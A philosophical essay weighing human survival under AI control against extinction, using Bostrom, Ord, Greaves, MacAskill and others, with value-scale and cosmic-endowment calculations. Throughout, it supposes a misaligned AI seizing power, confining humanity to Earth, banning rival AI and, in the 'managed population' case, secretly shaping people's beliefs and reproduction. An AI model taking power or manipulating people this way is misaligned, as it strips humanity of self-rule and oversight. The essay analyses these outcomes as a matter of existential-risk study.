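# How bad human survival under AI control would be compared with extinction

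## What survival under AI control means and how it can be compared with extinction

Debate about the dangers of advanced AI is mostly about human extinction, but an AI that took control of the world might leave people alive. They could be healthy and well fed and still have no say over what happens to them or to anything beyond the Earth. Whether that would be much better than extinction or nearly as bad depends on what makes the future valuable, and people who have thought hard about the question disagree.

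The idea that humans might survive under the control of machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". *The Press* later pointed out that he went on to develop the letter's ideas in his novel *Erewhon*. Butler supposes that machines evolve much as animals do, except that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection, and that they will one day hold supremacy over the Earth. Humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought man would be "probably better off in his state of domestication" than in his present wild one.

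Butler gave two reasons for expecting machines to treat people well. The first was that people generally treat their animals kindly, and he even held that meat-eating had made the lower animals happier. The second was that machines would need people to breed, feed and repair them. Both reasons look weaker now. The philosophers Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *No Easy Eutopia* that farming now gives tens of billions of animals a year lives of misery. Butler himself recognized that machines would depend on people only until the machines could reproduce on their own. An AI with factories and robots would not need people in this way.

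After describing a comfortable servitude in the letter, Butler nevertheless calls for "war to the death" against every machine. Some of this is surely a joke, but he never takes back the claim that servitude would be comfortable, so he must want the war to prevent something other than misery.

### Custody and its two forms

AI custody is a lasting state in which humans survive but AI systems hold effectively all power over their future. It is one form of disempowerment, humanity's loss of the ability to determine its own future. Extinction is the extreme form, because it leaves no humans to determine anything.

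Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint distinct from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and note that people could reach it while numerous and prosperous. They set two conditions: humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and it has no realistic way to regain that influence. Heavy reliance on machines does not meet the second condition, since people often hand over decisions while keeping the power to reclaim them. A temporary loss of control does not meet it either. Because custody must be lasting, establishing it requires showing both that a population is powerless and why its powerlessness would never end.

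The definition leaves open how the AI came to power. It might seize control, or people might gradually come under its control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe how the economy, culture and the state could each gradually stop responding to human preferences. It also reports three ways in which the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) says an AI takeover could disempower people. AI systems might actively exercise power over humans, undermine people's power to acquire desirable things (which Bales calls incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement).

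An AI could permanently prevent humans from reaching other stars but otherwise let human society develop in its own way, or it could shape that society. This difference matters when evaluating how bad survival under AI control would be.

In the self-governing reserve, a billion people live on Earth in good health and run their own local affairs. They can argue about schools, change their laws and invent new religions. The AI stops them from leaving for space or building a rival AI, and it alone decides what happens everywhere else. The managed population is just as large and comfortable, but the AI also shapes its culture, beliefs and reproduction. People in it may sincerely hold all their opinions without ever learning that the AI arranged for them to do so.

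The two futures have the same number of people living equally pleasant lives, so anyone who judges a future only by those two things must rate them equally. Anyone who finds the managed population worse must also value something else, such as self-rule or people coming to their beliefs for themselves. The two futures are less distinct than their descriptions suggest, though. To enforce a ban on rival AI in the reserve, the ruling AI would presumably have to watch laboratories and chip factories, and perhaps discourage certain kinds of curiosity. If enforcement were strict enough, the reserve would start to resemble the managed population.

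### Custody in the classifications of catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. This definition covers some futures in which humans survive, and survival under AI control is an obvious candidate. Existing classifications of existential catastrophes could all include it, but under different categories.

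The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the maximum that physics and economics allow.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", so that only a small part of the possible value can come about and no one can feasibly put it right.
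- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Bostrom, however, uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which presumably includes an AI built on Earth. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its makers intended or humans would endorse. If such an AI took over, reached technological maturity and spread through space to no good end, intelligent life from Earth would have realised its potential badly. In Bostrom's classification, that is a flawed realization rather than extinction or permanent stagnation, whether the AI killed everyone or kept a billion people in comfort. His own example of a flawed realization is a future in which unconscious machines replace biological minds. If "humanity" instead means human beings, the outcome in which the AI keeps people alive counts as permanent stagnation, as does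 Bostrom's case of a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

Bostrom describes the other three classes as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. That claim needs testing for custody, and parts of his own paper count against it. He grades the severity of a risk by what happens to the people it affects, and an existential risk must be at least "crushing", which means it brings death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The inhabitants of the reserve are healthier than most people today and suffer neither, unless the reduction is measured against lives they might have had. He also grants that calling a future dismally flawed is a value judgment. He expects general agreement that the description fits a small population living in misery in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused. Without the misery and the ecological damage, much of that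 agreement may disappear.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three futures that could be locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. He divides dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the outcome, but each person's rational choices keep it going. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people want it.

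If the people of the reserve resent the fence, they live in an enforced dystopia, though an unusual one because the enforcer need not be a person. If they stop minding after some generations, it gradually becomes a desired dystopia. The managed population is a desired dystopia almost by definition. Michael Aird quotes Ord's own examples of desired dystopias in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. They include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion and worlds that never recognise some key form of harm. The inhabitants of those worlds make the mistake themselves, whereas the AI produces the managed population's approval, so that approval is very poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

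Ord argues that a world can be in a terrible state even if everyone in it is healthy. In a passage that Convergence Analysis reproduces, he compares a civilisation that gives up further progress to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child does not suffer at the time, but the parents may have locked in a catastrophic outcome for it. He holds that merely locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. He leaves the threshold for such a catastrophe vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential is gone and very little remains.

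MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, write that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability across the board) that disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. This would be an existential catastrophe even though humans survived. The example shows less than it seems to, because MacAskill and Assadi stipulate the near-zero value rather than infer it from humanity's panda-like situation. A reader who thinks that a billion good lives in every generation are worth a great deal can accept their logic but deny that a future in which AI conserved humanity on that scale would have near-zero value.

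In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone, but finds that this leaves out too much, including a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live very badly. She proposes using extinction as a benchmark instead. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if it is at least nearly as bad as humanity dying out early, even if people survive it. On this definition, we have to compare custody with extinction before we can call it an existential catastrophe, which seems the right order.

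Greaves warns that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which people dispute. A person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people, makes it less clear how bad extinction is. Others give the relief of suffering strong priority over happiness, or believe that other species would be better off without humans. If extinction were a small loss, even a fairly mild form of custody could be "about as bad as extinction". Greaves observes that people with such views are still likely to regard a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. They would need a different benchmark to classify it as one.

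Greaves raises another difficulty that applies directly to custody. Shortly after a takeover, nobody can be certain that it is permanent. If an existential catastrophe is defined by how things finally turn out, people in the first year of custody could not know whether they had lived through one. Greaves therefore turns to definitions based on lost expected value, where expected value is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. People can then judge the event by the odds at the time, including the chance that humans regain control.

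### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Classing both extinction and survival under AI control as existential catastrophes can hide a large difference in how bad they are. Bostrom recommends, as a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, that altruists maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. If both outcomes count as existential catastrophes, maxipok taken literally gives no reason to prefer one to the other. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule would be sound if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or extremely good, but they doubt that futures divide so neatly. If some futures fall in between, survival under AI control might be one of them, and comparing it with extinction would require a numerical estimate of the difference in value.

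Put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one that humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. They also give quantities of value a meaning through gambles, and the same method places custody on the scale. Compare custody for certain with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. Find the *p* at which neither option is better than the other. Then the value of custody is

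*V* = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

A value of 0.1 means that certain custody is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts that value should prefer the gamble if the chance of the best future is 11%, and custody if it is 9%.

*V* also gives "nearly as bad as extinction" a precise meaning. Extinction falls short of the best feasible future by 1, and custody falls short by 1 − *V*. If *V* is 0.1, custody is 90% as bad as extinction by this measure, but it is still better than extinction. Moving ten percentage points of probability from extinction to custody would do as much good as moving one point from extinction to the best feasible future.

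On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, custody would have a negative value if it were worse than extinction. To find that value, we can ask what odds would make a gamble between the best feasible future and custody exactly as good as certain extinction. If the odds are even, custody has a value of −1.

The zero point for this comparison has to be defined carefully. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly, so how people die doesn't affect the measure. AI complicates the comparison because it would outlive humanity. If it filled the galaxy with happy minds it created, the future would still have value after human extinction. Measuring what human survival adds therefore requires comparing futures in which the AI does the same things elsewhere and the only difference is whether humans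 are alive.

The gamble can be applied even to wonderful futures. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms no one and to live beyond Earth if they choose. By their own common-sense intuitions, a guarantee of this utopia is better than a 0.1% chance of any better future with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. That puts the utopia above 0.001 on the scale, which is a weak lower bound. If, as Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude, only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, then a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of many futures that would seem truly wonderful. A future could therefore score low on the scale even if it offered a life that anyone alive today would be glad to have.

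Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that some reasonable moral views do not allow the quantitative comparisons of value that this method requires, though they think a wide variety do, including views that do not judge acts only by their consequences. The method also cannot separate how much a person values custody from how much she objects to the bet. Someone who believes it is wrong to stake humanity's existence on any gamble, however favourable, will turn down very good odds and so give custody a value near 1, even if she thinks it a poor sort of future.

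### Two opposed verdicts

One possible score for the reserve is very close to 0. Someone would naturally reach this score if they held an impersonal view, on which an outcome can be worse because good lives never come to exist, and also thought that twice as many good lives are twice as good. One planet is a minute part of what a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and the AI has taken the rest. The billion survivors are a real gain over extinction, but that gain is tiny compared with the loss.

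On the other view, custody is far better than extinction. People who would have died go on living, fall in love and raise children, and most of them would not notice the loss of distant galaxies in their daily lives. The reserve would then rank high on the scale, and it would look reckless to take a 90% risk of losing those lives for a chance at a grander future.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, can be used to argue either that survival under AI control is much better than extinction or that it is nearly as bad. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and the death of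 the last survivors would prevent nearly all of human history. If humans in a reserve survived for that billion years, custody would avoid most of what made extinction so terrible on Parfit's figures. Bostrom extends the same reasoning beyond the Earth. On that scale, a billion years on one planet is a tiny fraction of humanity's possible future, and custody would lose most of the rest.

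## What share of the possible future survivors would keep

If an AI takes the rest of the reachable universe and leaves humans one planet, the simplest way to score the outcome is to divide what the survivors keep by what they could have had. How tiny that fraction is depends on how much matter and energy a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use, which people who write about the long-term future call the cosmic endowment.

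### The size of the endowment

The expansion of space is accelerating, so most of the galaxies we can see are already out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe.

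*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimated that robotic probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. At 80% they could reach 762 million, and at 50% only 116 million. Even the highest of these figures is lower than Ord's 20 billion, partly because the paper counted only bright galaxies. It also assumed that the probes coast, so the expansion of space slows them down, while Ord's figure is for light. A craft that kept restoring its speed would get further. By Ord's rule, one that averaged half the speed of light would reach an eighth of his 20 billion galaxies.

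A disagreement of this size would not much affect the division below, and neither would a late start. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable every year, but waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of the total out of reach. Humans who lost control for a while and then regained it would have lost very little through the delay itself, provided the AI had not used up the rest in the meantime.

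### Dividing the reserve by the endowment

Bostrom starts with the Earth, where a population of one billion lasting a billion years would live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. The self-governing reserve has the same population, so its totals would be the same if it lasts as long as the planet stays habitable.

Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, assuming that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. His lower bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience if future minds run mostly on computers, as emulations of human brains. This assumes that a star can power 10⁴² computer operations a second, that emulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, and that stars last five billion years on average. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at a time and support 5 × 10³⁴ years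 of life over its lifetime.

The reserve's share is therefore

10¹⁸ ÷ 10³⁴ = 10⁻¹⁶ if only biological lives count, and

10¹⁸ ÷ 10⁵⁴ = 10⁻³⁶ if emulated lives count as well.

The first result is equivalent to keeping one habitable planet out of 10¹⁶. Bostrom's assumptions imply roughly 10¹⁹ stars. Ord's range for the number of stars is a hundred to ten thousand times higher, which would lower the share to between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻²⁰.

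The purest form of the argument that custody is nearly as bad as extinction assumes that value is proportional to years of life and that the best feasible future would use most of the endowment. The share of the endowment that survivors keep is then also the value of custody on a scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). Someone who puts custody at 10⁻¹⁶ on this scale should give up a guaranteed reserve for one chance in a million billion of the best future, even if losing the gamble means extinction.

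An AI might leave humans more than a planet. The table applies Bostrom's assumptions to larger grants, using Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way. The total for emulated lives on Earth assumes that people may use only the sunlight that falls on the planet, about one two-billionth of the Sun's output by Ord's figures.

| What humans keep | Biological life-years | Share of 10³⁴ | Emulated life-years | Share of 10⁵⁴ |
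|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Solar system | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10³⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁴⁶ | about 10⁻⁸ |

The solar system adds nothing to the biological total because Earth is its only naturally habitable planet, although people could presumably build habitats elsewhere in it. A galaxy would give survivors about 250 million inhabited worlds, but only about a forty-millionth of the endowment. The galaxy's share is about a billionth by Ord's figures for starlight, and one 20-billionth by Moorhouse and MacAskill's count of galaxies. On a strictly proportional view, even an AI that was extremely generous by ordinary standards would hardly change the verdict, because survivors would need about 2 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies for custody to score 0.1.

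How much of the possible future survivors would keep can depend more on whether we count emulated minds than on how much of the universe the AI leaves them. A single star used to run emulated minds would support more years of life than Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans in the whole accessible universe.

### Cheap comfort and scarce matter

The division treats a year of life in the reserve as no worse than a year anywhere else, which may seem too optimistic about life in custody. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that it is about right. Farmed animals suffer because people benefit from the process that hurts them. A superintelligence with mature technology would need nothing from humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. It could also provide good living conditions easily. An AI that knows how to do nearly everything physics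 allows would still be short of matter, and of time to reach distant matter before the expansion of space carries it away. Medicine, housing and good teachers would take very little of either. Nesov sees no reason why an AI that cares enough about humans to keep them would look after them poorly within the resources it allots them.

The AI could not give humans more matter without a significant sacrifice, because every star they receive is one it cannot use for its own ends. Nesov therefore thinks the lasting loss would come from having limited resources. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so human minds with a small share of it could never grow to match the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and even black holes are evaporating, a small store of energy would run down and lives would have to end or shrink.

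On Nesov's account, the survivors themselves lose years of life and room to develop, even though the division seems to be about people who will never be born. Bostrom similarly argues that with mature technology a person could live indefinitely, and that the amount of life available to her would depend on the resources she controlled.

The survivors might not feel this limit for a very long time. If a billion of them shared one star, each could command the computing power of 10¹⁶ human brains, on Bostrom's figures. Even the sunlight that falls on Earth would be enough for about five million brains each. It is hard to picture someone with that much room to grow feeling cramped, even if she would be tiny compared with an AI that held the other stars. In the self-governing reserve she could not grow that far, because the AI forbids rivals and would surely regard a mind of that size as one. For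 billions of years, this ban would limit people much more than any shortage of matter.

Nesov's argument also supports a weaker conclusion about quality of life than it appears to. If supporting people takes few resources, the AI has one less reason to give them bad lives, but it still has to want the kind of life that they would recognise as good. It could maintain the managed population with as few resources as the self-governing reserve. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of human welfare might provide lives that meet its own mistaken standard very well.

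### A small share of an enormous total

Roughly a hundred billion people have been born so far. The 10¹⁶ lives in a long-lasting reserve would be about 100,000 times as many, and they would be healthy. They would be no shorter or less happy because a much larger number of lives had been possible. If the reserve lasted only a million years, a thousandth of the time, it would still contain about a hundred times as many lives as all of history to date.

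A world without disease or war, full of friendship and discovery, could score only one hundred-thousandth on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale if it were small compared with what was possible. A score that low doesn't necessarily mean a barren world with a few people struggling to survive.

Whether the share or the total matters depends on the choice being made. If an AI has already taken control and the only open question is whether it will kill people or keep them, the best feasible future is no longer available, so measuring survival as a share of it doesn't help us decide what to do. Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk holds even if we count only life on Earth. He calculates that if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The same calculation applies to making an AI a millionth of a percentage point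 more likely to spare humanity for a billion years.

The share matters when the best future is still possible and effort put into one outcome cannot go to the other. For example, someone might have to choose between research that makes a hostile AI more likely to spare people and research that makes a hostile AI less likely to exist. On the proportional view, raising the probability of the best future by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the probability of the reserve by 10¹⁶ percentage points, which is impossible because a probability cannot rise by more than 100. The first kind of research would then be worth doing only if it took almost no effort away from the second. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, some much weaker than others.

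### Does twice as much life have twice the value?

Bostrom explicitly assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, regardless of when they take place or whether the people already exist. On this view, better lives in the reserve could not close the gap. Even if life there were a thousand times better than life elsewhere, the reserve's share would rise only from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³.

The assumption also has consequences that many people would refuse to act on. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that such views can seem fanatical. Bounded views, on which each added life counts for less as total value approaches a ceiling, were developed partly to avoid this. The division also gives no value to what the AI does with the other galaxies,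 which might be wrong.

The best feasible future may also be the wrong comparison. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than most others, so a human civilisation could settle every reachable galaxy and still waste nearly all of their potential. A typical human-directed future might therefore score very low too. If it scored one millionth as high as the best feasible future, custody would look much less bad by comparison, but the typical future would still be worth ten billion reserves.

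### Could anyone settle the galaxies?

Armstrong and Sandberg make a concrete case that settlement is possible. In their plan, machines mine Mercury and turn the material into mirrors and solar collectors that orbit the Sun. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work speeds up, and on their assumptions the machines use up the planet in about 31 years. Fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns then fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds whatever is needed next. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so the plan sends 40 to each galaxy. Their most demanding design needs about six hours of the Sun's total output. If the copying device had to weigh 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the same design would need 11,400 years of that output, which is still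 very little on a cosmic timescale.

All this assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. Nobody has built a device remotely like the 30-gram one. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) quotes the astronomer David Kipping, who leaves particular technologies out of his own model of intergalactic spread because he finds that assumptions about advanced behaviour "often age poorly".

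Ord thinks it is very unclear whether a civilisation could come close to the physical limits he describes. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. A civilisation spreading at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one spreading at close to light speed. Ord's limits also assume that the standard account of dark energy is correct.

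Settlers might not fill the space they can reach, either. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) models the settlement of a galaxy and finds conditions under which many worlds stay empty because civilisations die out before settling them. Settlers might also lose their reason to expand. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) describes a superintelligence that expands only to achieve some result in its home galaxy. It would presumably stop once settling further away brought it no benefit. On Ord's figures, only around 2 billion galaxies are near enough for a craft to reach them and send a message home. People who valued distant lives for their own sake would have reason to go further.

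The reserve's biological share would still be practically nothing if several of these doubts were correct together. If spacecraft reach only a tenth of the speed of light and settlers die out on 99 of every 100 worlds, the endowment shrinks by a factor of 100,000, and the share rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹¹.

Survivors would keep more than a tiny share of the possible future only if nobody can ever leave the solar system and only biological people count. Earth would then be nearly the whole endowment, and the reserve would keep nearly all of it. If emulated minds also count, the Sun alone could support 5 × 10³⁴ years of life, and the reserve's 10¹⁸ years would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of that.

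### Would digital minds count?

Computers might one day reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious, in which case the figure of 10⁵⁴ would describe unconscious machinery rather than lives. Even if digital minds are conscious, people disagree about what they are owed and whether a future made up mostly of them would be good. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on a view that gives special importance to human values, a civilisation could lose almost everything worthwhile if digital beings came to dominate it through their numbers.

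Doubt about digital minds has little effect on the result if we use expected values. If someone is 99% sure that software can never be conscious, the remaining 1% still adds 10⁵² years of life to her expected total for the endowment, far more than the 10³⁴ biological years. On her view the reserve's share is about 10⁻³⁴, barely different from its share on a convinced believer's view. Bostrom similarly gives his largest estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and finds that it still dominates the expected total. He adds in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way. A sceptic could fairly object that a method is flawed if it gives her near-certainty almost no weight.

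### Thorstad's objections to the large numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most sustained criticism of figures of this kind. One of his objections, in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), is that they are based on how many people a place could support rather than how many will live there. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, so a civilisation with room for 10³⁴ years of life might use only a small part of it.

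His other main objection, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), concerns how long humanity will survive. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. A risk of 20% a century gives four more centuries, and a risk of 1% gives 99. The expected future reaches a billion years only if the risk is no more than about one in ten million per century. Anyone who thinks this century is very dangerous and also expects an astronomically long future must therefore believe that the danger will drop sharply and stay low.

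Custody could be better than freedom on the same measure that makes custody look worthless in this objection. An AI that wanted to keep its reserve going would presumably protect it from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. If free humans stayed on Earth and faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, they could expect about 10,000 more years. A well-guarded reserve that lasted a billion years would contain about 100,000 times as much life. That advantage would depend on the AI continuing to want to guard the reserve.

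The usual reply is that some free humans would settle beyond Earth. Bostrom expects the danger to fall once people have self-sustaining colonies, because a disaster on one planet could no longer kill everyone. He also thinks that a mature civilisation would have few dangerous technologies left to discover and would be better at foreseeing threats. Humanity would therefore need good luck for only a fairly short period. At a 1% risk per century, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, which could be long enough to reach many nearby stars. A cosmic future would then be quite likely, and the best feasible future would certainly include one.

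Distance gives settlers less protection from dangers that travel with them. A hostile AI could follow them, and Ord thinks ideology or war could spread between settlements until the expansion of space isolates each group of galaxies, in about 150 billion years. He also considers that the settlers' values might drift until very different aims replaced the original ones. If any of this is likely, free humans have less to lose than the largest estimates would imply. But on the proportional view, a guaranteed billion years in the reserve would be worth more only if free humans' chance of filling the accessible universe with good lives were below one in 10¹⁶.

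## When the lost share matters less: ceilings on value and the worth of what the AI builds

The proportional argument assumes that twice as many good lives are twice as good, and that whatever the AI builds with the rest of the universe is worth nothing. Many people would reject at least one of these assumptions, and doing so can greatly change the value of custody.

### Custody under a ceiling

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the general form of one family of bounded views as

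*V* = *f*(total wellbeing),

where *f* always increases but never passes a fixed upper limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, behaves in this way. It is almost a straight line for small numbers and flattens out just below 1 for large ones. We can write

*V* = tanh(*W* ÷ *W*₀),

where *W* is the number of good lives of a century each, and *W*₀ fixes how many lives it takes to get near the ceiling. A future with *W*₀ lives has 76% of the maximum value, and one with three times as many has more than 99%.

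The self-governing reserve would contain 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years. On Bostrom's lower bound, the accessible universe could hold 10³² biological lives. The value of that many lives is practically at the ceiling for every *W*₀ in the table, so the last column also gives the reserve's score on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future.

| *W*₀ (lives) | *W* ÷ *W*₀ | Value of the reserve |
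|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10,000 | practically 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 0.76 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 10²¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

If *W*₀ is 10¹², custody is about as good as anything humanity could achieve. If it is 10³⁰, custody is worth only a hundred times more than its proportional share, which is still almost nothing. Most of the change happens over a narrow range. Raising *W*₀ about thirtyfold, from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, lowers the reserve from above 0.99 to 0.1.

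Emulated minds, which lowered the reserve's share by 20 orders of magnitude, don't change these scores, because the best feasible future is already at the ceiling without them.

### What common-sense utopia can support

The usual case for a ceiling on value is that people refuse certain gambles, such as giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. A ceiling also deals with the St Petersburg paradox, in which a prize doubles each time a coin lands tails. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who values prizes in proportion to their size should pay any price to play. A ceiling limits what the game can be worth.

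Refusing the gamble is good evidence that value has a ceiling, but poor evidence of how high it is. Suppose the utopia's population of a hundred billion lasts a billion years, for a total of 10¹⁸ lives. Anyone who refuses must value the utopia at more than 0.001, which on the tanh formula requires a *W*₀ below 10²¹. The reserve then scores at least 10⁻⁵. That minimum is a hundred billion times its proportional share, but at that score custody would still be nearly as bad as extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill use 0.8 as an illustrative score for the utopia on bounded views, which implies a *W*₀ of about 9 × 10¹⁷ and a score of 0.011 for the reserve.

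The reserve reaches 0.1 only if *W*₀ falls to 10¹⁷. The utopia is then so close to the ceiling that trading it for the best feasible future would be wrong even if the risk of extinction were one in a hundred million. Some people may be that cautious, but that much caution is a far stronger commitment than refusing a 99.9% risk.

All this treats the reserve as a smaller version of the utopia, but its people lack the utopia's freedom to live beyond Earth. Somebody who refuses to gamble the utopia may be protecting that freedom, so her refusal may be weak evidence about the value of custody. She would probably refuse to gamble the reserve at the same odds too, but that only shows its value is above 0.001. To show that custody is much better than extinction, she would have to prefer the reserve to something like an even chance of the best feasible future.

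Someone who uses a very low ceiling to defend the value of human survival also has to accept the strange consequence that most of the survivors' descendants add almost no value. With *W*₀ at 10¹², the reserve passes 99% of the maximum after about 300,000 years. If everyone in it then died painlessly, almost nothing of value would be lost, although 99.97% of its billion years remained. This contradicts Parfit's judgement that the death of the last survivors would be so terrible because of the long history it prevented.

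### Doubts about ceilings

Moorhouse and MacAskill, like *Beyond Existential Risk*, take bounded views seriously but doubt that they make very good futures easy to reach. One problem is that the ceiling has to fall in a convenient range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it but high enough that the world isn't close already. If the world were already close, humanity's long future would add little, and there would be no case for protecting it on those grounds.

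The effect of a ceiling also depends on what it applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural version limits the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Everything humans could do would then be a small addition to an enormous total, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Twice as many human lives would again be about twice as good, and the reserve would again be worth roughly its proportional share. This approximation works for a curve that levels off slowly, such as *W* ÷ (*W* + *W*₀), but tanh flattens so abruptly that even an addition that is small relative to the universe's total can be too large for the curve to be treated as straight.

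A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. This leaves the scores in the table unchanged, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. Such views can rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

Suffering further complicates bounded views, which can either subtract bad things from good things before applying the curve or apply the curve to each separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one that has 5 units of good and no bad. If *W*₀ is 3 units, subtracting first gives the mixed future a value of tanh(9 ÷ 3) = 0.995 and the purer one tanh(5 ÷ 3) = 0.93. Applying the curve separately leaves the purer future at 0.93 but lowers the mixed one to 0.68, because its good things are near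 their ceiling while its one unit of bad still counts almost in full.

They find separate counting more natural, and it makes the value of large civilisations very vulnerable to even a tiny proportion of suffering. Suppose the utopia is halfway to the ceiling and suffering counts as heavily as happiness. A civilisation that settled every reachable star would lose half its possible value if one star system's worth of resources went to producing suffering. If ten of the roughly 10²² systems were used this way, its score would fall to about 0.00003. A reserve without much suffering would score about 0.005, so custody could be better than a human civilisation that spread everywhere and was almost entirely happy.

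Subtracting first avoids that result, but it implies that a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness would be as good as extinction, and that adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it odd that such a small change could matter so much.

It is also hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain. Having ten times as many seems about ten times as bad, however many there were to begin with. If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, even a minute chance of a hellish future can outweigh everything good that humans might do, and human extinction could plausibly be an improvement.

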